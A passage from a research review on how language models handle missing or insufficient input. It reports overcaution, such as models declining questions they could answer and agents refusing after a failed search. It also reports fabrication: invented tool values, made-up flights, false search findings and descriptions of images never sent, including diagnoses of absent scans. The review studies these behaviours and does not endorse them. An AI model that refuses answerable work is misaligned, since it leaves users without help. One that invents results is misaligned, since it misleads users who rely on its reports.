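*EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on questions about land-use changes, which they answer by searching and measuring satellite images. Twelve of the questions have too little evidence for an answer, and each model tried each one three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 attempts, while Kimi K2.5 abstained in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in 5.

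Some of the cautious models also declined questions they should have answered. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra declined 38.8% of attempts at questions that required recognising something in the images, usually without having looked at an image. It declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 12 of those 25 right every time. Opus 5.5 declined only 4.2% of recognition attempts, yet it abstained in 35 of the 36 attempts where the evidence was insufficient. A model can evidently do well on both kinds of question, although the twelve questions with insufficient evidence are a small basis for comparing models.

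*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then repeated the questions with the correct option replaced by a wrong one. Abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, OpenAI's Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points).

The models differed far more in how often they abstained when the right answer was present. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while Astra did 63% of the time. Their abstention therefore seems to depend mostly on general caution and only slightly on whether the answer is missing.

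Removing the right option from a multiple-choice question is an unusual way to remove signal, however, because a model can detect the gap only if it can already identify the right answer. If it can't, the options are equally plausible to it in both versions, and it has no reason to abstain more often when the right one is missing. In EarthRecord, the models could look for the evidence and fail to find it. The two results may differ because the gap was easier to detect in EarthRecord.

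### Shortened prompts

Prompt compression removes information from inputs that originally had enough. Section four mentioned that *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* found more hallucination with every method, and that the shorter length might have been to blame. The detailed results help to separate the two. The researchers generally removed about half of each text, and checked 120 replies by hand for each kind of task. These are the figures for questions about long documents:

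| Prompt | Replies containing a hallucination | Average share of a reply's statements that were hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 33% | 8% |
| Words deleted at random | 65% | 48% |
| Compressed with LLMLingua-2 | 27% | 14% |
| Compressed with LongLLMLingua | 24% | 12% |

LongLLMLingua takes the question into account when it decides what to keep. It led to far less hallucination than random deletion that removed a similar amount of text, so length alone can't explain the increase in hallucination. But random deletion also leaves broken sentences, and the paper notes that models often fill these in with their own content. The damage could come from lost facts or from text that is hard to read.

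The claim that every method increased hallucination also needs qualifying. With either of the two better methods, fewer replies contained a hallucination than with the full text, but those that did contained more of them. With 120 replies per row, the drop from 33% to 24% could be chance. It may also be real, since compressing a long document removes distractions as well as facts. The three models in the study, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are now old.

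Compression can also make a model refuse. In *LatentPress*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) turned long texts into a much shorter series of vectors that a model reads in place of words. They list "unanswerable collapse" among the failures, in which a model declines a question that it answers from the full text. Qwen2.5-7B replied "unanswerable" to a question about a research paper when the text was compressed to an eighth of its length. At the same compression, it also said that a character in a story was homeless, although he was a guest in someone's home. Xu and colleagues don't report how common either failure was.

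They also tested ordinary written summaries on 500 questions about a user's past conversations, including some about things the user had never mentioned. With summaries about a twelfth as long as the originals, Qwen2.5-7B correctly declined 97% of the questions about things never mentioned. But it correctly answered only 1.7% of the questions that drew on several conversations and 1.6% of those that involved dates or the order of events, because the summaries had dropped the details it needed. The scores don't show how many failures were refusals and how many were invented answers.

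If Qwen2.5-7B mostly refused, those refusals were justified, because the summaries it was given didn't contain the answers. The user, who did mention the date, still gets a useless reply, but because the summary left the date out. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B, given even shorter summaries, correctly declined only 30% of the questions about things the user had never mentioned, and presumably made up answers to most of the others.

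## Retrieved documents and tool results that lack the answer

In the experiments so far, a person usually decided what the prompt left out, but in many products software fills in part of the prompt and can leave out the answer without anyone noticing. In **retrieval-augmented generation**, a search program finds passages that look related to the user's question and puts them in the prompt for the model to answer from. An agent, a model that can take actions, requests information itself by calling tools such as a search engine or a customer database, and receives the results as text.

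### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question as having sufficient context if it has a plausible answer given the information in the supplied text. One example asks which country Ali lives in. The text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because he might live in Paris, Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes it sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to Marseille.

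Insufficient context ranges from text that almost settles the question to text that has nothing to do with it, so it can still carry a lot of signal. For example, if a model is asked which country Ali lives in and the context gives only the place name "Paris", "France" is a good guess, because most people called Ali who live in a place called Paris presumably live in France.

Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context also doesn't require the text to be true. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests small models with passages in which a plausible wrong answer replaces the right one, and treats abstention as the correct response. These passages still count as sufficient context. A model that repeats the planted answer is wrong but hasn't fabricated anything, because its input supports the answer.

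### Documents and abstention in 2024

Joren and colleagues gave several models questions from three public datasets, with up to 6,000 tokens of documents per question. One of the models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also judged whether the documents were sufficient to answer each question. Its judgments matched human labels in 93% of 115 cases.

Adding documents made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any contextual information may make a model more confident, and therefore more likely to hallucinate than to abstain.

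A fall in abstention can be appropriate, because many of the documents did contain the answer. Joren and colleagues link Gemini's 100% abstention rate to FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. The documents were sufficient for 77.4% of those questions, so an ideal model would have stopped abstaining on most of them. A smaller model, Mistral 7B, shows why it helps to look at wrong answers too. When it got documents on one collection, its abstention fell from 29.8% to 11.8% and its wrong answers fell from 63.6% to 59.4%, so its share of correct answers rose.

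The prompts' wording may also have contributed. The prompt with documents told models to end with "The answer is:" and didn't mention that they could say "I don't know". The prompt without documents that the paper gives for Mistral did mention it. If the larger models got similar prompts, they had permission to abstain only when they had no documents.

When the context was insufficient, the large models were still right 35–62% of the time. Some questions had a yes-or-no answer or only two candidates, so guessing often worked. Others needed one more fact or inference, which the model could supply. A passage might list the actresses in a film but not the television role that one of them was known for. In other cases the model could give the whole answer without the context, or the judge had mislabelled the context. Joren and colleagues think knowledge from pretraining explains most of these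 correct answers. So we can't count every answer given with insufficient context as a fabrication.

The 115 human-labelled cases give clearer evidence because Joren and colleagues chose them to depend heavily on the context. The context was insufficient in 52 of them.

| Model, with insufficient context | Abstained | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.1% | 19.2% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 15.4% | 23.1% |
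| Gemma 2 27B | 55.8% | 34.6% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.8% | 36.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0% | 40.4% | 9.6% |

All five models abstained at least half the time here, although the paper is better known for finding that models hallucinate instead of abstaining. They still gave wrong answers to 15% to 40% of the questions.

### No document and a useless document

With no document, a model has only the question and its own knowledge. A document that lacks the answer may add no signal, but it does add names, dates and numbers that the model could wrongly give as the answer. To measure the difference, an experimenter has to ask the same questions with no document, with one that lacks the answer and with one that contains it.

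*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites an earlier result in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context. Some of that increase may be due to harder questions, if the first figure covers all the questions and the second only those for which the search failed. The paper's own test used twelve small and medium-sized open models, with instructions to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient documents, and they refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient documents.

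A document that lacks the answer can still be helpful. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, found that a small model, Qwen3-4B, got only 1% of one set of questions right with no documents, but 23–30% right with documents that judges had labelled insufficient. Either the documents contained useful hints or the judges missed some answers.

Kochergin and Konovalov also found a flaw in a common way of building such tests. Experimenters often assume that a question is unanswerable if the search did not return the documents that the benchmark lists as relevant, but other documents may contain the same fact. Between 28% and 72% of the contexts assumed to lack the answer did contain it, and the share was larger for better search methods. A test that relied on this assumption would count many well-supported answers as failures to abstain.

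#### Models that decline too much

Some models instead refuse to answer when the documents lack the answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that, without documents, correctly answered that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers. When a search returned passages that didn't mention his team, the same model replied "Not enough information". Given three true but irrelevant passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. It was following instructions to answer only from the passages, but the user would have been better off without the search.

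*MuninAI* (2026) describes the same problem in a system for research groups. When the search missed the right document, models declined to answer because the retrieved abstracts didn't contain the value, even when they could have answered from memory. One model ended its turn without a final answer on 162 of 199 queries. *MARO* (2026) cites recent work that found models either overconfident or overcautious about the documents they receive.

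Retrieval also changes how models decline. *DeclineCraft* (2026) compared 14 model families on questions whose answers appeared only on web pages the models could not access. Without search, 32.4% of replies rejected the question's premise, for example by saying that an event had not happened. After one search, the share fell to 13.8%, and most families mainly said they did not know. Since the questions came from recent pages, some of the rejected premises were probably true. Telling a user that a real event never happened is a fabrication, although some scoring schemes would count it as abstention.

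#### Search tools that refuse

*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of a useless result with an empty one. Ordinary search tools return their best-ranked passages even when nothing in the collection answers the query, so a failed search looks the same as a successful one. The paper examines what agents would do if the tool reported the failure.

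The researchers took 557 questions from two public sets and gave agents a tool for searching 21 million Wikipedia passages. To make a question unanswerable, they deleted the articles that contained the answer and any other retrieved passage that mentioned it. They checked all 266,969 passages the agents saw in these runs, and none contained the answer. In one condition, the tool returned the irrelevant passages that remained. In another, it returned only a short message saying that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information.

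The table covers the 257 questions from one of the sets. "Right" means the agent answered correctly from memory. The remaining runs ended without an answer.

| Agent | Abstained: irrelevant passages | Abstained: refusal | Wrong: irrelevant passages | Wrong: refusal | Right: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% | 90.7% | 79.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% | 99.6% | 69.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
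| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 34.2% | 50.6% | 37.4% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 35.0% | 35.4% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% | 2.7% | 52.9% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| Search-R1 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 94.2% | 92.6% | 5.8% |

Nearly all of the two Qwen models' wrong answers depended on the tool returning passages. Qwen3-8B still abstained on 85.6% of these questions when the tool returned only an empty list, without the message. It abstained on just 20.6% when the tool returned the irrelevant passages with a warning that they might be irrelevant. None of these inputs carried any signal about the answer, so the lack of signal can't explain the difference.

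When agents saw irrelevant passages, 65% of their wrong answers copied a phrase from one of those passages. Most of the wrong answers seem to come from giving a worthless input too much weight, which is closer to the weak-prior account of psychosis than to the strong-prior one. Under the claim being tested, that models fall back on their priors when evidence runs out, the wrong answers should have come from memory. The 65% figure may exaggerate the role of the passages. Chandradevan and colleagues note that Claude often searches for an answer it already suspects, which would tend to return passages that mention that answer.

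Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, by contrast, rarely abstained, whatever the tool returned, and mostly answered from memory. A line in the system prompt telling them to answer "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence had more effect, but even then they abstained on only about 17% of the unanswerable questions, averaged over both sets. In the refusal condition, Opus 5.5 was right as often as it was wrong. The scoring matched strings, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct but worded differently. Facts that a model knows aren't confabulations, but the scores don't show whether the models told the user that an answer came from memory, which would matter to anyone relying on the search.

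In EarthRecord, the same Opus 5.5 abstained in 35 of 36 attempts when satellite images gave too little evidence. It is very unlikely to have memorised how much forest a particular district lost, but its training data probably included the Wikipedia articles that Chandradevan and colleagues deleted. Whether a strong model abstains may therefore depend as much on whether the question seems answerable from memory as on what its tools return.

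Search-R1 is the clearest case of confabulation in the study. Its developers trained this small model to search by rewarding exact matches with the right answer, so "unknown" never earned a reward. After a refusal, it searched more often and then answered anyway. In 72% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, its reasoning included a finding it had never seen. For example, after four refusals in a row, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." This is true in *Hamlet*, but it didn't come from the search. We would expect this behaviour from Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring.

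### Tools that return no usable value

Questions about Wikipedia leave some doubt about what a model already knows. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) avoids this doubt by asking about things that don't exist. Its 1,024 test items cover 16 fictional internal systems, such as those of a bank, a hospital and a warehouse. A typical item asks for the balance of a made-up account or a made-up patient's latest haemoglobin value. The test software forces the model to call the relevant tool, and every call returns the same unusable result, so retrying doesn't help.

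The results fail in eight ways, and each appears eight times in every system. Two are **signalled failures**, in which the tool reports an error or a timeout. The other six are **unsignalled failures**, in which the result has the status "ok" but contains no usable value.

A second model then put each reply into one of four categories. In these examples, the tool returned the string "#Zx!!" where the account balance should be.

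| Label | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Gives no value and blames the failed result | The service returned something unreadable |
| Unfaithful refusal | Gives no value but invents a reason | The assistant has no access to balances |
| Hedged | Gives a value with a warning | The balance is "#Zx!!", which may be corrupted |
| Fabrication | Gives a value without a warning | The balance is $4,182.30, or is "#Zx!!" |

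The main results exclude 336 items that asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, because the model could truthfully refuse them on those grounds. That left 688 items, or 86 for each type of failure. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given a "deployment" prompt that resembled one a company might use and told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. It gave 96 fabrications and one unfaithful refusal, so 14.1% of its replies were dishonest. With a neutral prompt that left out this instruction, the rate was 10.2%.

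| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies, deployment prompt | Dishonest replies, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A placeholder saying the value is redacted | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| A garbled value | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable data | 18.6% | 7.0% |
| Data without the needed field | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| An empty result | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| A result cut off before the value | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| A server error | 0.0% | 1.2% |
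| A timeout | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Apart from some of the outdated data, none of these results contains any information about the requested value. Yet the rate of dishonest replies ranges from zero to nearly half. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the most important factor is whether the tool signals its failure. The 172 error and timeout trials produced no dishonest replies, so the true rate for signalled failures under this prompt is probably below about 2%.

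Among the unsignalled failures, the two worst types both put something where the answer belongs, while an empty or truncated result leaves that place visibly blank. This fits the prediction from the Charles Bonnet research, although an empty field may simply be easier to recognise as a failure. The order of the milder types is weak evidence, because it changes between the two prompts and the gap between empty and truncated results under the deployment prompt is only seven replies against three.

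However, the fabrication rates combine invented balances, such as "$4,182.30", with copied placeholders, such as "The balance is [REDACTED]". Copying a placeholder without explaining it is unhelpful but unlikely to mislead anyone about the amount. The two types with the highest rates are also the ones that offer a string to copy, so much of their lead may come from models copying text carelessly rather than seeing an answer in noise.

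The 14.1% depends on the benchmark's equal mix of failures, so it doesn't estimate how often agents mislead people in practice either. The rate could be close to zero at a company whose tools always report errors and far higher at one whose database silently redacts values.

The main results come from one model. Sethi and colleagues tested three others (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss) under only three of the prompts. All three fabricated more under the deployment prompt than under the neutral one, by 6 to 17 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family as the main model, judged the replies, and one person checked its labels on a sample of 30. The person and the judge agreed on 94% of the sampled items that counted towards the main results.

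Popular toolkits for building agents seem to have the same weakness. The researchers tested the standard prompts of three, and CrewAI's did worst, producing dishonest replies 24.7% of the time, though the procedure differed slightly from the main experiment's. None of the nine toolkits they examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. In the main experiment, adding a line that required the model to report whether retrieval had worked cut the rate of dishonest replies to under 1%.

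### Zero rows from real services

Sethi and colleagues used simulated tools, whereas Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) queried live commercial services for *SilentProbe*. In one people-search service, a query for the job level "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 results. The same query with "vice_president" returned no results and no error. An agent that hasn't seen the service's list of accepted terms can't tell whether no such people exist or the service didn't understand the term.

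Twelve models worked on ordinary tasks likely to trigger this problem, and each agent could read the results and try again. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with zero rows. The agents tried another value in only 11 of these and never found the right one. For example, one tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", when the correct value was "it".

In most of the 94 runs, the agent hedged its final answer. Li and colleagues say this does not support the idea that agents blindly report false negatives. Still, the agent told the user that nothing matched in 41% of the answers, did so without any hedge in 28%, and invented a figure in 12%. In one run, the agent stated that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies, although the service had returned nothing.

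The invented figures are plainly fabrications, and one model produced 8 of the roughly 11 cases. The false negatives are harder to classify, because an agent that reports no matches after seeing zero rows has some support for that claim. Li and colleagues blame the services, not the models. In control runs where the query worked, the agents did not claim that data was missing.

Hedging was common here but almost absent from Sethi and colleagues' test, where it occurred once in 5,111 replies. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. Sethi and colleagues count a reply as hedged only if it gives a value with a warning, while an agent in the other study could hedge a statement that it had found nothing. Zero rows also give more reason for caution than a result marked "ok" that contains a string.

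SilentProbe was written by people with a commercial interest, since they are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach the services. The paper also reports that 384 attempts with two further services produced no empty results of this kind. One service accepted standard language codes that every model knew. The other described its options for a car's condition as "used or new", and when users asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" ones in all 23 queries, which returned results that looked fine but did not answer the request.

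#### A number of the wrong kind

That last case suggests that a missing answer can be harder to spot when the result contains something similar than when it is empty. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied an example from an archive that numbers documents and scanned pages separately. The user wanted the number of a scan, but the tool's output contained only document numbers and a web link. Three recent models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) gave 120 answers to such questions, with output that clearly labelled each number as a document number. The models said that no scan number was present in only seven answers. In most of the others, they gave the document number or part of the link as the scan number.

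These models are much newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the problem has persisted in better models. Better labelling did help with other kinds of omission. When a search returned the first 20 of 4,772 documents and the output was labelled that way, none of the 120 answers claimed that the archive held only 20, compared with 62% when the output read only "Found 20 document(s)". A false total based on the shorter output is closer to a misreading than a fabrication, because the tool's wording suggested it. The scan results are different because the label contradicted the answer.

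### A flight table without a search

A tool can also fail before it runs. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) describes such a failure in tests of a travel agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user asked for flights from London to Rome payable with loyalty points. A software check reported that everything was ready, but the search component never started, and the model received neither flights nor an error.

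The user then asked for the flights under 10,800 points. The model listed two in a table, BA234 for 10,000 points and VS123 for 9,500. Neither was among the 48 flights that the search should have found. The flight numbers and prices looked ordinary, and the user continued narrowing the list.

| The user's request | Real flights that matched | Flights shown |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,800 points | 27 | 2 |
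| Morning departures only | 19 | 2 |
| At least two seats | 17 | 2 |
| The cheapest | 1 | 1 |
| All the morning ones again | 19 | 2 |
| The three earliest of those | 3 | 2 |

After the model first invented flights, it sorted and filtered them. In a second conversation, about flights from New York to London, the user raised the price limit, and the model added three more made-up flights to fit it. Fabrication built up over this conversation, but the model's input included its own earlier replies each time, which is enough to explain the buildup.

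Hoang went through 1,306 turns and found that the model made up a table only when it hadn't received the one the user was asking about. It also sometimes corrupted data it had received, for example by cutting off a long table or garbling a flight number.

In this system, the model fabricated when the result was missing entirely, while Qwen3-8B abstained most of the time when a search tool returned an empty list. An empty list shows that a search ran and found nothing. The travel agent's model had no such evidence, and everything else in the conversation implied that there were results. The user mentioned "the ones" under a certain price, and the system required a reply with a slot for flights. As in the "White Christmas" experiment, the context suggested that something was there, but the input didn't contain it.

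The system's instructions made the problem worse, because until Hoang repaired them they contained worked examples that led the model to answer instead of searching. After the repair, searches failed less often, but when one did, the model still tended to invent a short table, with 1.4 flights on average. Hoang works for the company that runs the travel service. The version that made up flights was a reconstruction of an older design in which the model retypes the search results. The company's current version takes its tables directly from stored search results, and after the same failure it showed the user an empty table.

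## Missing images and silent recordings

Like the travel agent's conversation about flights, a question about a missing photo implies that there is something to describe. Because the question and the picture reach the model separately, an experimenter can leave out the picture and keep every word of the question, which is the nearest equivalent to covering a person's eyes.

### Questions about pictures nobody sent

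Asadi and colleagues define a **mirage** as an answer that describes an image the model never received, without any sign of doubt. To measure how often this happens, they built Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, skin lesions, birds, circuit diagrams and handwritten notes. They sent each question with no image and no further instructions, then used GPT-5 to check whether the reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

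The models were mostly the leading ones of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and their mirage rates averaged more than 60%. Their answers were often very specific. Asked how many people were in a crowd, Gemini 3 Pro answered ninety-eight. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were given the same question about a tissue slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro identified the language of a newspaper as Spanish, and at a lower reasoning setting as Chinese, citing text from the page both times. These contradictions show that the models weren't inferring the details from the questions.

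The scoring could undercount or overcount mirages. "This looks like a plaque, but I can't be certain" is a fabrication, because there is no lesion, but it doesn't count as a mirage because it expresses uncertainty. A model that declined to interpret medical scans and didn't mention the image could be counted as having produced a mirage.

Next, the researchers told the models that they were helpful vision-language assistants and should base their statements on the visual evidence. Instructions like this are common in tests of these models. Most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%, even though one might expect the instruction to draw attention to the lack of evidence.

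The models noticed missing images more often in ordinary chat apps than through the programming interfaces that developers use. When the researchers added the words "Number of attachments: 1", the models produced mirages in the apps about as often as they did through the programming interfaces.

These additions work like Orne's panic button. They give no information about the picture, but they make it seem more likely that there is one. The original questions also suggest that a picture exists, and Phantom-0 has no neutral versions of them, so it can't separate the effect of the missing image from the effect of the suggestion.

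#### Diagnoses of absent scans

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image: a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They attached no images and sent each request 200 times, changing only the random seed.

"Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases outnumbered them overall. Common diagnoses included melanoma, other cancers and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. Someone whose photo of a mole failed to upload could therefore be told they have skin cancer, or get a different answer by asking again.

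Asadi and colleagues describe this as a bias towards disease. Such a bias would be serious in a clinic, but it may be a fairly accurate prior for a model's training images. Published medical images usually show an abnormality, and people who ask for a diagnosis are more likely to be ill than people in general. The prompt also pushed the model towards an answer by stating that there was one attachment and asking for a "final diagnosis". This test covered only one model, and in Phantom-0, GPT-5 interpreted an equally imaginary chest X-ray as normal.

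### Good marks without the pictures

Many benchmarks for these models consist of multiple-choice questions about images. To find out how much of a model's performance depends on the images, Asadi and colleagues calculated a **mirage score**:

mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

Four models tested on six benchmarks, two of which use videos, kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when the images were missing. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and medical benchmarks tended to be at the high end.

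For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without images. It scored 61.5% with images, so its mirage score is 71% (43.8/61.5).

However, the mirage score includes lucky guesses. With five options per question, random guessing would get 20% right. If we subtract 20 points from both accuracies, GPT-5.1 kept 23.8 of 41.5 points, or 57%. The problem is worse for VQA-RAD, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that got 75% right with the scans could guess at random without them and still have a mirage score of 67%.

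Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them. Counts elsewhere in their paper don't support this for Gemini 3 Pro. On MicroVQA, it got 32% right without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical exam questions, it got 38% and 78%, a gain of 40 points.

A high mirage score mostly shows that the questions themselves carry signal. It doesn't mean that a model confabulates a lot, because the prompts for the multiple-choice tests told the model that it must select an answer, so it couldn't abstain. To demonstrate the signal in the questions, the researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions, this model outperformed all the leading models they compared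 it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It can only have used general medical knowledge and patterns in how the benchmark words its questions and answers.

The researchers also removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without images, which left about a quarter of the questions. With the images restored, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the remaining MicroVQA questions was only 15.4%, worse than random guessing. GPT-5.1 may often have stuck to the wrong option it had chosen without the image, even with the image available, as we would expect if its prior was too strong. But the remaining questions may also be hard.

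### Saying that the image is missing

In most of these tests, the model was not told that the image was missing. For comparison, Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images, but told it that the image had been removed and asked it to make its best guess and explain its choice.

Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks the researchers tried. One of them, MMMU-Pro, covers 30 academic subjects. GPT-5.1 did better in 23 of these when the researchers left out the image without saying so, and better in five when they told it to guess. It did equally well in the other two.

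Both conditions contained the same signal about the answer, so the model must have used it differently. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess becomes more conservative and relies on the obvious clues in the question, while a model behaving as though there is an image draws on subtler patterns to construct a plausible one. They also found that Gemini 3 Pro became more accurate when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that models have learned some of the benchmarks' patterns, or even some of their questions, from their training data.

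That explanation is possible, but when the researchers told the model that the image was missing, they also asked it to guess and write a reason. The added instruction contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still included the instruction to answer from the image. Any of these changes could have lowered accuracy. To separate them, the researchers could tell the model that the image is missing and then ask for its most accurate answer. They also ran the comparison on only one model.

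A developer who chose between these two prompts by accuracy alone would pick the one that led the model to make up images.

### Black images and wrong images

An image can also be present but useless. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models on ten benchmarks. They asked each question with four different images: the right one, another from the same benchmark, one from a different benchmark, and a plain black rectangle. For the last three, they counted "I cannot answer based on the given image" as the correct reply.

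The reported mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% understate how often the models answered when the image was unsuitable. They are percentages of all items, including the quarter that had the right image and couldn't count as mirages, so the highest possible rate was 75%, which three of the models reached. Multiplying the rates by 4/3 gives the share of unsuitable images that received an answer, which the table shows for six of the models. The table's last column comes from a second test, in which the model first had to classify the image as related to the question, unrelated or blank, and to decline to answer unless it was related.

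| Model | Unsuitable images answered: plain prompt | Unsuitable images answered: classify first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | nearly 100% | 79% |
| BLIP2-OPT-2.7B | nearly 100% | 100% |

The first column overstates how much the models made up. If the question is whether a patient's heart is enlarged and the researchers swap in another patient's X-ray, the model can't tell that the image was swapped, and an answer that the X-ray supports isn't a fabrication. But such swaps can't explain most of the result. Even if Opus 4.8 had answered every question that came with a different image from the same benchmark, it must also have answered at least 65% of those with a black rectangle or an image from another benchmark. For GPT-5.4, the minimum is 95%.

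The plain prompt also made it hard for the model to object, because it told the model to answer directly without explanation and to answer multiple-choice questions with only a letter. The second prompt gave the model both a way to decline and a reason to inspect the image, so we can't tell which helped the larger models more.

Asking a model to classify the image first doesn't always work. Several small models still treated most images as related. Phi-3.5-Vision made the opposite mistake and called nearly all of them unrelated. It answered only 12% of the questions with unsuitable images, but it would be useless in practice.

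A wrong image seems harder to notice the more it resembles the right one. Miah and colleagues measured how well Qwen2.5-VL-7B could tell related from unrelated images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.84 when the unrelated image came from another benchmark and 0.76 when it came from the same one. In one case, GPT-5.4 identified something near the front wall of the abdomen as free air when given the right scan, and as "the liver" when given an unrelated image.

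The research on Charles Bonnet syndrome suggested that noise should cause more fabrication than a blank input. These studies can't show whether that holds for images, because the version Miah and colleagues call "blank/noise", their fourth, contained only black rectangles, and Asadi and colleagues left the image out. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so we can't conclude from their rates that a black image is worse than none.

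### OpenAI's missing charts

Developers have run tests like these too. In the CharXiv test from the first section, GPT-5 gave far fewer confident answers about missing charts than OpenAI's earlier model o3. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety, explains part of the difference. During training, OpenAI removed important content from users' requests, disabled tools or made them return errors, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task.

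The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, where GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions it should have declined, up from 44% for o3. Training a model to detect missing attachments evidently doesn't enable it to detect every kind of missing information.

It didn't last either. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, gives results for the next two versions. This time OpenAI separated prompts with a strict output format, such as "Only output an integer", from more lenient ones.

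| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chart, strict format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing chart, lenient format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing tool that returns errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Deception in ordinary use | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized following instructions when they conflicted with abstaining. That accounts for the gap between its two results, but not for the rise from 34.1% to 54% with lenient formats. The strict format also can't be the whole cause, because it made no difference to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 must have become more likely in general to answer without a chart, even though it was deceptive less often in ordinary use.

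The increase from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret because the GPT-5 report counted replies that a classifier labeled deceptive, while the GPT-5.1 report describes counting replies in which the model attempted an answer.

GPT-5.2's results also resemble those of Sethi and colleagues, who found almost no fabrication when a tool reported an error. When the browser returned errors, GPT-5.2 was deceptive 9.1% of the time, far less than when a chart was missing without any notice. But GPT-5 did about equally well on both tests, so this weakness isn't inevitable.

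OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asks for much less context than GPT-5.2 in health conversations, and lists this as a weakness when information may be missing. Together with GPT-5.4's results on black and wrong images, this suggests that newer models don't automatically get better at noticing gaps in their inputs.

### How Whisper transcribes

A speech recogniser gets only sound, with no question to suggest that there is something to hear, which makes it closer to a person in a silent room. The most studied one is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of audio. It is not a chatbot, but it produces text in much the same way:

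1. The software divides the recording into windows of 30 seconds and pads shorter recordings to that length.
2. One part of the model, the encoder, converts the sound in the window into numbers.
3. Another part, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time. Each token depends on the encoder's numbers and on the text so far.
4. The decoder also gives a probability that the window contains no speech. If this is above a threshold, normally 0.6, the software can throw the transcript away.

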